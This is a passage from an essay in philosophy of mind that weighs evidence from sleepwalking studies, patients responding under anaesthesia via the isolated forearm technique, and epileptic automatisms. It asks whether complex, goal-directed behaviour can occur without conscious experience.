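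B rules out a mind that is directed but not conscious. The trial couldn't show that Parks had such a mind. The court had to decide whether he acted voluntarily, so the experts addressed that question, saying that he couldn't have intended what he did, understood its consequences or stopped himself. A person having a vivid nightmare could lack all these abilities and still be conscious. Nobody recorded Parks's brain activity that night, and even some basic facts are unclear. According to the judgment, the victims were asleep in bed when he attacked them, but Scientific American's *What Sleep Crime Tells Us About Consciousness* reports that he attacked them only after they tried to wake him.

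The neurologist Frank Ervin gave a reason to think Parks was unconscious. He said that in slow-wave sleep the cortex is "effectively in coma", and that deeper, older structures control a sleepwalker's movements, as they do when simpler animals get about and respond to things. But Merker places the brain's model of its surroundings in structures like these, and Barron and Klein think that model supports a basic form of experience. Even if Ervin was right about the cortex, it wouldn't follow that Parks experienced nothing.

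Criminal cases are also poor evidence of what sleepwalkers can do, because experts use their beliefs about sleepwalking to decide which cases are genuine. The sleep specialist Michel Cramer Bornemann, whom Scientific American interviewed, investigates crimes that people may have committed while asleep. He looks for violence that is brief, close at hand and without a motive. One of his patients, a diagnosed sleepwalker whom the article calls Benjamin Adoyo, killed his wife in 2005 and was hazy about the details. Bornemann concluded that Adoyo wasn't sleepwalking, because Adoyo had been on the couch while his wife slept in the bedroom, he attacked her in several ways over a prolonged period, and the couple had fought that day.

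This reasoning is sensible, but a 23 km drive also fits Bornemann's criteria poorly. The verdict doesn't settle whether sleepwalking is always brief, because anyone who thinks it is can conclude instead that Parks was awake. Recordings of ordinary episodes are much better evidence.

### A brain that is partly awake

The first scan of a sleepwalker's brain dates from 2000. In Scientific American's *Are Sleepwalking Killers Conscious?*, the neurologist Claudio Bassetti and his co-writers describe how his team monitored a 16-year-old boy for two nights. On one of them, the boy rose from deep sleep with his eyes open and a scared expression. Half a minute after he began sleepwalking, the team injected a weak radioactive tracer. Such tracers collect where blood flow is highest and stay there, so a later scan shows roughly which parts of the brain were active at the time of injection.

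*SPECT during sleepwalking* (Bassetti et al., 2000) reports a brain scan of a boy while he was sleepwalking. Activity had risen in the posterior cingulate cortex, near the back of the brain's midline, and in part of the cerebellum, while large areas of the frontal and parietal cortex remained inactive. The paper called sleepwalking "a dissociation between body sleep and mind sleep". The scan doesn't fully support that description, because it measured blood flow and couldn't show whether the boy was experiencing anything.

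Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and a few of these patients have also had disorders of arousal. Terzaghi, Sartori and colleagues (2012), in *Dissociated local arousal states underlying essential clinical features*, recorded confusional arousals in one such patient. Areas involved in movement and emotion, including the motor cortex and the amygdala, were awake. Parts of the frontal cortex were still asleep, and so was the hippocampus, which is needed to store memories of events. People whose hippocampus is asleep could easily have an experience without remembering it, so sleepwalkers' amnesia is weak evidence that they are unconscious.

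All this evidence has limits. Castelnovo (2022) points out that a tracer scan gives a single snapshot and can't show how an episode develops. Electrodes inside the brain cover only the places where doctors suspect seizures begin. Even *Confusional arousals during non-rapid eye movement sleep*, which had a larger sample than most, covered only 19 episodes from five patients. *Violent and Complex Behaviors and Non-Restorative Sleep*, a review, reports that the pattern varied between patients and between episodes in the same patient, and that fast and slow rhythms sometimes occurred in the same region at the same time.

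Researchers can now record many more episodes by placing 256 electrodes on the scalp and estimating where in the cortex the signals come from. Amacker and colleagues used this method with 19 children and 22 adults to compare 84 episodes with 146 ordinary movements during deep sleep, such as turning over or scratching. The two can be hard to tell apart. Three specialists watched the videos but couldn't agree on 81 of the 311 events, so the researchers excluded those.

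In both children and adults, slow waves over the centre and back of the head weakened within about 5–10 seconds of the first movement, as they do when people wake. Slow waves over the front of the head stayed stronger than they had been in stable deep sleep. Fast activity, which is typical of waking, increased almost everywhere, including the front. The frontal cortex therefore seems to be in a mixed state, not simply asleep, although muscle activity produces fast signals too and may account for some of the increase.

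Parts of the brain can also sleep separately in healthy animals. David Rector and James Krueger recorded from small columns of cells in the cortex of rats, each responding to one whisker. Some columns behaved as if asleep while the rat was awake, and others as if awake while the rat slept. Amacker and colleagues suggest that in disorders of arousal, the brain begins to wake normally, but the change doesn't spread to the frontal areas that help people weigh goals and control their emotions.

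This would explain why sleepwalkers have so little of what Bayne calls central coordinating agency. It wouldn't show that they have no experience, since a person may have an experience without being able to check it against the rest of what she knows. One of Cataldi and colleagues' patients thought her baby daughter had fallen off the bed and that she had to find her, although the patient was in a sleep laboratory and there was presumably no baby there.

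### Asking immediately

Cataldi and colleagues questioned people as soon as an episode ended, to give them less time to forget. They recorded 22 adults with disorders of arousal on an ordinary night and again after 25 hours without sleep. During the second recording, they also played increasingly loud tones in deep sleep to make episodes more likely. After each episode, the experimenter called the person's name over an intercom and asked what they had experienced just before. Anyone who couldn't describe an experience had to say whether they had experienced something but forgotten what it was, or had experienced nothing.

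Three experts watched videos of 102 possible episodes and agreed on 75. The researchers were able to hold interviews after 57 of these:

| Report | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Experience, with some content** | 32 | 56% |
| **Experience, but no content** | 14 | 25% |
| **No experience** | 11 | 19% |

People said they had experienced something after 81% of these episodes. The share for all 75 could be lower, because some people fell back asleep before they could answer. If none of the episodes without an interview involved any experience, the figure would be 61%.

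The share could also be higher, because people may have forgotten some experiences completely. If they forgot one in ten, the 46 reported experiences would imply about 51 in total, and only about 6 of the 57 episodes would have lacked experience. If they forgot one in five, every episode could have involved experience. That rate is plausible, since people couldn't recall the content of 14 of the 46 experiences they did report.

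The recordings give some reason to take the "no experience" reports at face value. In the 20 seconds before people moved, the back of the cortex showed weaker slow waves and more fast activity in those who later reported an experience than in those who reported none. The difference was similar, though less certain, for people who recalled having an experience but not its content. Cataldi's group had earlier found the same pattern before reports of dreams. If the 11 reports of no experience were all due to forgetting, it would be surprising that the back of the brain was more deeply asleep beforehand.

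But the recordings aren't a fully independent check, since researchers identified the pattern from people's reports, and deeper sleep at the back of the brain might also make experiences harder to remember.

A different pattern distinguished people who remembered the content from those who had forgotten it. Those who remembered had more wake-like activity around the right hippocampus before they moved, and weaker slow waves in frontal and parietal areas during the episode. These areas may therefore matter more for remembering and describing an experience than for having it.

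### Does complex behaviour go with experience?

Most episodes in Cataldi and colleagues' study began with people opening their eyes, looking surprised or perplexed and turning their heads as if to find out what had happened. They did this even when no tone had sounded and, in nearly all cases, even when they later reported no experience. One man sat up with a frightened expression and afterwards said only that he had turned over in bed. Cataldi and colleagues suggest that a burst of activity in the brain's arousal systems sets off this standard reaction whether or not the person is conscious.

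Behaviour became more varied when an episode lasted more than about 30 seconds. People searched the sheets, looked under the bed, grasped at things that weren't there, gave a military salute or held one side of an imaginary conversation. These more individual behaviours tended to occur alongside reports of experience. Episodes in which the behaviour clearly matched the reported experience lasted 37 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for those with no reported experience.

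This gives some support to claim C, that behaviour without consciousness must be fragmentary or rigid. But the longer episodes also give the brain more time to wake up. A more awake brain may both produce richer behaviour and be more likely to have experiences, without the experiences contributing to the behaviour.

Valomon, De Cuntis and colleagues (2026), in *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*, made the comparison with complexity more directly, using a similar procedure with 22 people, 20 of whom had episodes in the laboratory. In a simple confusional arousal, a person might open their eyes, look around and make small hand movements. A complex one involved larger, purposeful movements, often with speech.

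| Type of episode | Number | Followed by a report of experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Sleep-talking, with little movement** | 28 | 56% |
| **Simple confusional arousal** | 28 | 33% |
| **Complex confusional arousal** | 26 | 61% |

The paper reports 79 episodes, but these counts add up to 82, so the percentages are best treated as approximate. Seven people had six or seven episodes each, which is more than half the total. A few people who moved a lot and remembered well could have produced much of the difference between simple and complex arousals.

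The figure for sleep-talking also makes it hard to treat complexity of movement as a sign of experience. Sleep-talkers hardly moved, but they reported experiences almost as often as people who had complex arousals. Most sleep-talking began in a lighter stage of sleep, and people reported experiences more often after episodes that began there. How deeply they had been sleeping may matter as much as what they did. (Speech is also complex behaviour in its own way, though about half the sleep-talking episodes consisted of a single short word or sound.)

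The most awkward cases for claim C are the roughly 39% of complex arousals after which people did not report any experience. In these, people moved purposefully with their eyes open. If they really experienced nothing, behaviour without consciousness can be more than a standard startle. But the movements were still brief, and some of the missing reports may reflect forgetting. Bayne counts intentional action as good evidence of consciousness even without a report, so he could reasonably say that these people were probably conscious.

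Children may not provide clearer examples of behaviour without experience than adults do. Amacker and colleagues note that slow waves over the parietal cortex fell later and less sharply in children than in adults, which fits the view that children have conscious experiences less often during episodes. But they describe the evidence for this view as limited, and they didn't collect reports of experience. Children also held imaginary conversations or pointed at things that weren't there in 12% of episodes, while adults never did, which suggests that children do have experiences during some episodes. They may be worse than adults at remembering and describing them.

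### Could a dream guide the body?

Even if most sleepwalkers have experiences, those experiences may not guide what they do. Most of the experiences that Cataldi and colleagues recorded were short scenarios, often with a danger to prevent. One person had to save ladybirds from dying, and another saw a piece of furniture coming down from the ceiling. Others had a single image, such as a green pasture, or a thought about taxes.

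The experts compared each of the 32 described experiences with the video of the person's behaviour. The two clearly matched in 15 cases (47%) and partly matched in 4. The experts found no apparent match in 11 cases, and in the other 2 the behaviour was incompatible with the report.

A mismatch between a person's report and her behaviour doesn't always mean that her experience was disconnected from her behaviour. Seeing a green pasture doesn't call for any particular action, and she may have been asked about an experience that began after she stopped moving. The two incompatible reports are harder to explain this way, but there are only two, and confabulation might account for both.

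A match between dream and behaviour is also ambiguous. The dream of danger may have made the person sit up and search, or the burst of arousal may have made them sit up, after which the brain produced a story to explain the alarm. Cataldi and colleagues are tempted by something like the second account, in which people interpret the sudden arousal as a danger signal and build a scenario around it, provided that the brain is already in a state that supports experience. The recordings fit this to some extent, since the signs of experience came before the movement, but they can't show when any particular content appeared.

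Even if a dream supplies a sleepwalker's goal, she may also need information about her real surroundings. A woman who dreams that furniture is falling towards her can duck without knowing anything about the real room, because "above my head" is the same direction in the dream as in the laboratory. But to run to the real door, she needs information about where it is. Either the dream would have to include the actual room, or visual information outside the dream would have to steer her. In the second case she would be a little like D.F., who consciously wanted to post a card while visual information guided her hand to a slot whose orientation she couldn't consciously judge.

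It's uncertain how much of the real surroundings gets into these experiences. Of the 18 experiences that people reported after a tone had set off the episode, only two contained a possible reference to the tone. This suggests that sleepwalkers' consciousness is often largely disconnected from their surroundings, like that of ordinary dreamers. Valomon and colleagues' participants seem to have been more connected. In 11 of the 36 episodes with an experience, the content related to the laboratory or the study, and after 15 of the 36, people said they had been aware of what they were doing. Their emotions were mostly neutral, whereas danger was common in the other study.

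A sleepwalking episode in which a dream provides the goal and unconscious vision guides the movement wouldn't refute B, because the person would have experience and it would help produce her behaviour. It would still be a strange perspective, because the place she experienced could differ from the place she was moving through, and the dream and the vision would work together only as long as the two places happened to match.

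### Why a bed in a laboratory is a poor model of a car

None of Cataldi and colleagues' patients left the bed, although a four-metre cable let them walk around the room. In 84 episodes, Amacker and colleagues saw one child try to sleepwalk. Both groups mostly recorded confusional arousals, and sleepwalking beyond the bed is rare enough that Bassetti's scan of a single boy is still important.

The recorded episodes were also very short. In Cataldi and colleagues' study, the median length was 22 seconds and the longest was 108 seconds. At an average of 60 km/h, Parks's drive would have taken 23 minutes, about 13 times as long as the longest recorded episode. Amacker and colleagues analysed only the first 15 seconds after people moved, and the slow waves at the back of the head were still weakening when that period ended. Nobody knows what the brain would look like after 20 minutes. It might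 become almost fully awake, return to sleep and wake repeatedly, or stay in the same mixed state.

We therefore can't infer from the laboratory results whether people who leave the house have experiences. If the link between longer episodes and reports of experience continued, most of them would. But they could be unusual, either because their frontal cortex is more deeply asleep or because the areas that control movement are more awake. The laboratory episodes are better evidence against the general claim that behaviour arising from deep sleep must be unconscious, because one common kind of such behaviour is usually conscious.

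### Sleepwalkers who are awake

Because people so seldom sleepwalk under observation, Kannape, Perrig and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct locomotor control and awareness in awake sleepwalkers*, looked for a difference in how sleepwalkers walk when they are awake. Cameras tracked the movements of eleven diagnosed sleepwalkers and eleven matched controls, and a life-size virtual body on a large screen moved as they did. They had to walk this body into a target about two metres away. On some trials the computer turned the body's path 5–30 degrees to one side, and they had to correct for it. After each trial they said whether the movement on the screen matched their own. In one block they also counted backwards aloud from 200 in sevens.

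People normally walk more slowly while counting, which suggests that the two tasks share some mental resources. When they counted, the controls slowed from 0.68 to 0.59 metres per second, but the sleepwalkers hardly slowed, from 0.73 to 0.72. Kannape and colleagues concluded that sleepwalkers walk more automatically, and that this may help them to walk at night without full consciousness.

The two groups also differed in how well they noticed the altered path while counting. Without counting, both noticed it on half the trials when the turn was about 13 degrees. With counting, the controls needed about 16.5 degrees and the sleepwalkers only 10.5. Kannape and colleagues took this to mean that the sleepwalkers had become better at detecting the change while distracted.

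The sleepwalkers may instead have become more willing to say that the movement wasn't theirs. While counting, they rejected 16% of the trials in which the screen showed their movements accurately, compared with 7% when they weren't counting. The controls stayed at 6%. The sleepwalkers' rejections rose about as much on accurate trials as on trials with a small turn, as a general shift towards answering "no" would produce. Phillips raises the same problem of caution for reports of unseen lights.

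Kannape and colleagues urge caution because the groups were small and the experimenters knew who the sleepwalkers were. The difference in speed is still interesting, because a person who can walk steadily while thinking about something else relies less on the parts of the brain that stay asleep during sleepwalking. But every sleepwalker in the experiment was awake, could see the target and was trying to reach it. People can walk automatically with a conscious goal, a dreamed one or none at all, so this ability doesn't show which of these a sleepwalker has at night.

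## What does responding under anaesthesia show?

Nobody can make a sleepwalker walk on request or choose how deeply she sleeps, but anaesthetists can choose a drug and dose, adjust the dose from minute to minute, and talk to the patient while the drug is working. During an operation, some patients squeeze the anaesthetist's hand when told to, and most of them remember nothing about it afterwards. If they also experience nothing at the time, then people can understand speech and act on it without consciousness, which casts doubt on claim C, that behaviour without consciousness must be fragmentary or rigid.

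### Pulling away from the knife

The simplest response to surgery is to pull away from the cut. Anaesthetists use this response to measure the strength of the gases they give. The minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC, is the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients keep still when a surgeon cuts their skin. Two animal experiments from 1993 suggest that the gas stops this movement mainly by acting on the spinal cord, rather than by making patients unconscious. Ira Rampil and colleagues removed the forebrains of rats, including the cortex, and found that MAC hardly changed. Joseph Antognini and Kevin Schwartz altered the circulation of goats so that the gas reached the brain but largely missed the spinal cord. It then took more than twice the usual concentration to keep the goats still.

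Withdrawal is coordinated in a limited sense, since several muscles work together to move the limb away from the injury. But the spinal cord can produce it without any information about where the animal is or what else it is trying to do. A patient's arm jerk under anaesthesia therefore fits claim C, but it isn't evidence about whether a perspective needs consciousness, because it doesn't indicate a perspective.

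Behaviour that depends on more of the brain disappears at lower doses. With the usual anaesthetic gases, half of people stop obeying spoken commands at roughly a third of the MAC, so over a wide range of doses a patient won't respond to speech but may still kick.

### Squeezing with every breath

Acting without a command seems to fail even earlier. Christian Guay, Emery Brown and colleagues studied this with a task from sleep research, training 14 healthy volunteers to squeeze a force sensor whenever they breathed in and let go whenever they breathed out. They then slowly infused dexmedetomidine, a common sedative, without further prompts. They counted a volunteer as unresponsive after five breaths without a squeeze, and as responsive again after five breaths with a squeeze, according to Neuroscience News' *Studying Consciousness Without Affecting It*.

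In Scientific American's *Consciousness Is a Continuum, and Scientists Are Starting to Measure It*, Guay and Brown report that the volunteers at first occasionally missed or mistimed a squeeze, then stopped squeezing altogether. Some 20 to 30 minutes after the infusion ended, all of them remembered the task and started squeezing again without a reminder. The researchers could time the change in brain rhythms to within five or six seconds, compared with 30 to 120 seconds in studies that rely on commands.

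An earlier study of the same drug had tested people with sounds. Its figure for loss of responsiveness, which *Pharmacodynamics of a stimulus-free behavioural paradigm to track conscious states during sedation* (2023) gives for comparison, was more than twice as high:

| | Estimated concentration in the brain (ng/ml) |
|---|---|
| **Stopped squeezing with each breath** | 0.92 |
| **Started squeezing again** | 1.43 |
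| **Stopped responding to sounds (earlier study)** | 2.06 |

Guay and Brown suggest that self-generated behaviour and behaviour prompted by someone else may have separate transition points. They also think commands rouse people who are drifting off, which would raise the figure for sounds. Both explanations could be true, and a comparison between separate groups of volunteers can't show how much each contributes.

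The researchers had predicted the opposite order for the first two figures, with people starting to respond again at a lower concentration than they had stopped at. The concentrations are estimates from a model of how the drug spreads through the body. If those estimates lag behind the actual concentration in the brain, they will be too low while the drug is building up and too high while it is wearing off, which would produce this pattern.

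A volunteer who has stopped squeezing may still be dreaming or thinking about something else. The task tests whether an intention keeps controlling the hand without external prompts, so it is a better test of agential unity than of experience. The intention also lasted through a long period in which it had no visible effect, because the volunteers later resumed the task.

### One hand left free

Most evidence about commands during surgery comes from patients who couldn't have moved in the ordinary way. Surgeons often need slack muscles, so anaesthetists add a muscle relaxant, a drug that paralyses the muscles but doesn't put anyone to sleep. In 1977 Michael Tunstall described a way to let such a patient signal that she was awake. He developed it for caesarean sections, where anaesthetists have traditionally kept doses low for the baby's sake. The isolated forearm technique works like this:

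1. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic.
2. He inflates a cuff around one arm until its pressure exceeds the patient's blood pressure, so that no blood reaches the hand.
3. He injects the muscle relaxant, which paralyses the rest of the body.
4. Once the relaxant has bound to the muscles and the remainder has left the blood, he can let the cuff down. Small electric pulses to the nerves show whether the free hand still twitches and the other one doesn't.
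5. He takes the free hand and tells the patient to squeeze. If she does, he can tell her to squeeze again if she is in pain.

Estimates of how many patients respond differ widely. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies of adults. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues tested patients at six sites in routine practice, just after the anaesthetist put a breathing tube down the windpipe. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues repeated the test on people aged 18 to 40, because the patients who responded in the 2017 study were younger on average (39) than those who did not (51).

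| | Patients | Responded | Remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linassi and colleagues | 1,131 | 393 (35%) | 30 of the 485 assessed |
| Sanders and colleagues | 260 | 12 (5%) | none of the 253 questioned |
| Lennertz and colleagues | 338 | 37 (11%) | nobody remembered the commands |

(Scimex's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be ‘conscious’ following intubation* adds that one of the 338 clearly remembered the surgery.)

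The 35% is a poor estimate of how often patients respond in ordinary operations. Rates in individual studies ran from none of 68 patients to all of 12, and in one group 47 of 50 women responded during a caesarean. Linassi and colleagues judged 16 of the 34 drug regimens to be light, and only seven of the 22 studies were randomised trials. Patients whose anaesthetists relied on a brain monitor responded more often during the main part of the operation (53%, compared with 26%), probably because the monitor's targets allowed too little of the drug. The 5% is probably too low for whole operations because it covers only the minutes after intubation, and Sanders and colleagues call it conservative.

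A squeeze doesn't always mean that the patient understood. Lennertz and colleagues also played nonsense statements. Thirteen patients moved after a command but not after nonsense, and four did the reverse, a difference only just larger than chance would produce. The other 20 of the 37 responders presumably moved after both, and some of them may have been reacting to a voice rather than to the words.

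Other responses are harder to dismiss. Five of the 12 responders in the 2017 study squeezed a second time to report pain, and Medical Brief puts the share among the young adults at about half. To do this, a patient has to combine what she hears with what she feels and respond with her hand. Nobody has shown anything like this with the masked words and pictures used in laboratory experiments. Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues (2024), in *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*, put 25 healthy volunteers under propofol and asked them yes-or-no questions after a painful stimulus. Ten responded. The researchers adjusted the dose from one volunteer to the next to find the borderline, so the 40% rate is not an estimate of how often this happens in surgery. In the responders, the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, was more closely connected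 with a group of cortical areas called the default mode network. But the two groups may also have differed in depth of sedation, so the connection could reflect either that or responsiveness.

### A pattern that was supposed to mean unconsciousness

Under many anaesthetics, recordings from the front of the head show large slow waves (delta) together with a rhythm of about ten cycles a second (alpha). Many researchers have taken this pattern, which is similar to one seen in slow-wave sleep, as a sign that the drug has made a person unconscious. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017) decided in advance that one patient obeying a command while showing the pattern would refute this view. They recorded 90 patients from the same international study, and six responded. Three of the six showed the pattern when they responded, and their recordings looked much like those of patients at the same hospitals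 who didn't respond.

One case is enough to refute the claim that the pattern guarantees unconsciousness. The pattern could still make unconsciousness likely, since 84 of the 90 didn't respond, although some people who respond also show it. The other three responders lacked it. They had received ketamine and less anaesthetic gas, so a single electrical sign may not work for every mixture of drugs. None of the standard indices of anaesthetic depth reliably separated the responders from the others.

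Muscles are another problem for measures of this kind. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues recorded six volunteers when they were awake, awake but completely paralysed, and paralysed and deeply sedated. They trained a program to tell the first state from the third, then tested it on the second. When the program relied on how varied the signal was, a popular measure of consciousness, it labelled every stretch from the awake, paralysed volunteers as unaware, because it had learned to detect scalp muscles. A program that used the strength of the alpha rhythm got 93% right, although different drugs affect alpha differently.

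Gaskell and colleagues' argument has one premise that a critic can attack, namely that a patient who obeys a command is conscious.

### Is the person who squeezes conscious?

Jaideep Pandit, an Oxford anaesthetist, has doubted that premise since 2013. He was responding to a study in which Ian Russell kept one forearm free in 34 patients. A third of them moved their fingers when told to, although the brain monitor suggested adequate anaesthesia. Live Science's *Strange New State of Consciousness Could Exist, Researcher Says* reports that Pandit was struck that none of them moved unprompted, since a conscious person who felt a surgeon cutting her would surely try to tell someone. He proposed that these patients were in a third state, which he called dysanaesthesia, in which they were neither conscious nor unconscious and could respond but weren't troubled by the surgery.

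In a published debate with Russell and Wang in 2015, Pandit ranked responses from no movement to movement the patient starts to alert someone, and argued that each level reflects a different mental state. Russell and Wang replied that the levels aren't so distinct and that the technique rules out the higher ones. They also thought that reading too much into the differences could lead to more patients waking up, and that it was safest to treat any response as consciousness.

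Their last point is good advice. An anaesthetist who follows it will sometimes give more drug than necessary, which is usually a much smaller mistake than leaving a patient conscious during surgery. That is a reason to act as if a response meant consciousness, but it isn't evidence that it does.

The later studies count against part of Pandit's original view. He thought the responders were presumably not in pain, but many reported pain when given a way to do so. He can still point out that they reported it only when asked.

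The breathe–squeeze volunteers, whom neither side had in mind, had mostly stopped acting on their own initiative at concentrations between 0.92 and 2.06, but could probably still have responded to a sound. Dysanaesthesia involves the same combination, but these volunteers were under a sedative that leaves people easy to rouse. This supports Pandit's view that people can lose initiative and still obey. It also suggests that the combination is poor evidence of missing consciousness, because someone dozing in an armchair may do nothing for an hour, answer when spoken to, and have been daydreaming the whole time.

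Pandit's position has also softened. In *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025), he declines to say whether any of these movements are voluntary or signify consciousness. He thinks patients seldom move unprompted during forearm studies partly because the commands come so often, and that they would probably move occasionally if left alone. He also says nobody has used the technique by simply waiting for patients to signal.

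To test this, an anaesthetist could teach patients before surgery to squeeze three times, without any prompt, if they find themselves awake. If patients who obey commands are in Pandit's third state, none of them should give this signal, whereas some should if they are fully conscious. A few clear signals would be strong evidence against a third state, but if nobody signalled, Russell and Wang could say that the patients were conscious and too drowsy to remember the plan, like the volunteers who forgot to squeeze.

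Neither result would settle whether the patients have experience. A patient who squeezes twice because it hurts has access to the words and to some state of her body, at least in the sense that both guide what she does. Russell and Wang treat that as enough to show experience. A philosopher who thinks access can occur without experience will want a further argument, and it is hard to see where one would come from when the patient can move only one hand.

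### Why do unparalysed patients not obey?

Pandit's strongest evidence concerns patients who have had no muscle relaxant. If light anaesthesia leaves a third of people able to follow commands, it should do so whether or not they are paralysed. In his first study he gave 100 patients commands every two minutes. Twenty-four moved during surgery, but none moved in response to a command. At the end, some moved to push out the tube in their throat, but they still followed no commands until they woke. A second study brings the total to 300 patients, none of whom responded to commands under anaesthesia.

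So patients with one free hand obey instructions but rarely move spontaneously, while patients who can move everything move spontaneously but never obey. Pandit explains this with an idea from the neuroanatomist Ray Guillery. When something touches an animal, lower parts of the nervous system start a movement at once and send the cortex a copy of the command along with the sensation. If the feeling of the movement then matches the copy, the cortex need not respond and the animal may never notice. A mismatch arouses the cortex, and Guillery even claimed that consciousness results from movement in this way. Merker's account of how an animal allows for its own turns is closely related.

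On this theory, when a surgeon cuts an unparalysed patient, she jerks, the jerk feels as expected, and her cortex stays quiet. In a paralysed patient, the brain sends the order to move but nothing moves, and the mismatch arouses her. If one hand is left unparalysed, she is aroused enough to follow a command, and the movement she then makes keeps her from waking further. Pandit connects this with a national survey in Britain, in which patients reported waking during surgery about once in 8,000 operations with a muscle relaxant and once in 136,000 without. The survey found lasting psychological harm only among patients who had received a relaxant.

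Pandit's evidence doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. An unparalysed patient has to be anaesthetised deeply enough to keep still, which takes far more gas than making her unable to obey commands. If she moves, the anaesthetist gives her more. In Pandit's first study, the 24 patients who moved needed extra anaesthetic, so those most likely to obey the next command were the ones whose anaesthesia was deepened. A relaxant removes this warning, so the anaesthetist can leave a paralysed patient lightly anaesthetised without noticing. That would account for both the survey's figures and the squeezes.

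Pandit replies that the comparison is fair because both groups had similar readings on the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from forehead electrodes. Readings of 40 to 60 usually count as adequate for surgery. But the index partly measures muscle activity, and when researchers paralysed awake volunteers, their readings fell as low as 44. A paralysed patient and an unparalysed one with the same reading of 55 may therefore be at quite different depths of anaesthesia, with the paralysed one nearer to waking. Comparing the groups at the same measured concentration of the anaesthetic, with the same painkillers, would be much more informative.

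Pandit acknowledges other weaknesses. Nobody predicted the pattern from the theory beforehand, and forearm patients usually know that someone will speak to them, which may prime them to respond. He also says that finding the same responses in both groups would undermine the explanation. Anaesthetists in Japan have since found one possible exception among 100 unparalysed patients. During the induction of anaesthesia, a 48-year-old woman squeezed once when a recording told her to squeeze, and once more when it told her to squeeze twice if it hurt. This ambiguous case doesn't refute Pandit, who said "never" of trials with other drugs, but we would expect such cases occasionally if the simpler explanation were right.

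A patient might also understand a command without moving. Researchers in Michigan found one healthy volunteer who was outwardly unresponsive under propofol but whose brain scans showed the activity typical of deliberately imagining something. Pandit's studies wouldn't have detected any such patients among his 300.

### Cooperating and forgetting

The most responsive patients behave in ways that anyone would take for ordinary waking conduct. Kamata and Masui (2023), in *Monitored Anesthesia Care Under a Combination of Low-Dose Remimazolam Infusion and Flumazenil*, describe a patient whose ear, nose and throat surgeon wanted her awake partway through a procedure. They stopped remimazolam and reduced another sedative. Within three minutes she was calmly following spoken instructions, and she let the surgeon examine her with a camera through the nose. Tunstall once went further and kept a patient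 largely awake during her operation, paralysed except for one hand, and "conversed" with her throughout. Pandit doubts that anyone would now think this wise or ethical.

Remimazolam is a benzodiazepine, a class of drugs that can stop people forming new memories at doses that leave them able to talk. According to Graham (2017), anaesthetics in general abolish memory at lower doses than they abolish consciousness. Between those doses, a person can be awake and cooperative but form no memory of it. In an extreme case from 1993, Russell gave 32 women midazolam, another benzodiazepine, with a strong painkiller for major gynaecological surgery. Twenty-three responded during the operation, but only three remembered any of it. He proposed calling the result "general amnesia" instead of general anaesthesia.

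The forearm studies also give a rough measure of how often people forget, which research on sleepwalking lacks. In the studies that asked about memory, 203 of Linassi and colleagues' 485 patients had responded and 30 remembered some of the surgery. Five of those 30 were in a study where nobody responded, so at most 25 responders remembered any of the surgery and at least 178 of the 203 (88%) did not.

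If the responders were conscious, a person who has an experience under these drugs has at most about a 12% chance of remembering it. As the earlier calculation for a 10% chance showed, learning that a patient remembers nothing then hardly changes the probability that she was conscious. Someone who agrees with Pandit that the responders weren't fully conscious can reject the 12%, but then needs evidence from the operation itself, because the patient's lack of memory afterwards is compatible with either view. A doctor who met one of Russell's patients only the next day, and who took amnesia as proof of unconsciousness, would have to call her answers during the surgery an automatism.

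## Do epileptic automatisms show what consciousness adds to behaviour?

Surgical patients with one free hand obey commands but rarely start anything themselves. Some people having epileptic seizures do nearly the opposite. They carry on with what they were already doing, such as walking home, and may not answer anyone who speaks to them. If they experience nothing during the seizure, the abilities they lose might be the ones consciousness normally contributes.

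### A pianist, a walker and a driver

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who treated epilepsy in Montreal, described three such patients in 1975. One was a serious piano student whose mother would notice a slight break in his practising, after which he went on playing skilfully for a while. Another sometimes had a seizure on his way home from work and kept walking through the busy streets. The third kept driving, and might discover later that he had gone through one or more red lights.

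Penfield was summarising what these patients tended to do rather than describing recorded episodes. The walker worked out that he had had a seizure from a gap in his memory of the route. If the driver remembered nothing of the junctions, he presumably heard about the red lights from someone else. The examples may also be unusually successful ones, because a patient who reaches home makes a better story about automatic skill than one who doesn't. *Video event data recording of a taxi driver* (Sakurai, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2014) describes a 63-year-old who hit a streetlight and whose in-car camera helped doctors to diagnose epilepsy.

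Penfield also gave a general account of automatisms, which Block quotes at length. During an automatism, a patient may wander in confusion, follow a habitual pattern, or carry out whatever purpose he had when the seizure began. He can make few, if any, decisions without precedent, and if he has to make one he may become unreasonable and even dangerous. He remembers nothing of the automatism afterwards.

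Penfield explained this by dividing the brain's work between a "highest brain mechanism", which plans, decides and directs attention, and a "computer", which handles sensation and movement. A seizure could disable the highest brain mechanism and leave the computer running the last task it had received.

### Does consciousness supply the flexibility?

The philosopher John Searle used these cases in 1992 to argue for a function of consciousness:

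1. During the seizure, the patients are totally unconscious.
2. They still do complicated things that appear to have a goal.
3. What they do is habitual, and lacks the flexibility and creativity of normal behaviour.
4. So consciousness adds flexibility and creativity, which is one reason it was worth evolving.

Searle's reading supports claim C, that behaviour without consciousness must be fragmentary or rigid. It also counts against claim B, that a single perspective needs consciousness. The walker keeps track of where he is, steers around people and heads for one destination. If he does this with no experience at all, he has a single perspective without consciousness.

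Robert Van Gulick had drawn a similar conclusion in 1989, but specifically about plans. He said that the patient, who loses experience but can still react selectively to his surroundings, shows how important experience is for constructing and controlling plans of action. On this view, the walker could avoid a pedestrian but couldn't work out a new route if the police had closed his street.

Block objects to step 1. When Searle and Van Gulick call the patients unconscious, both mean that they have no experience, and Searle denies that "conscious" has any other legitimate sense. But neither of them, nor Penfield, gives a reason to think that the patients have lost experience. The walker behaves as if he sees the people he avoids. If he finds his way by turning right at a red wall, there may well be something it is like for him to see the wall, and it may differ from what it would be like to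 see a green one.

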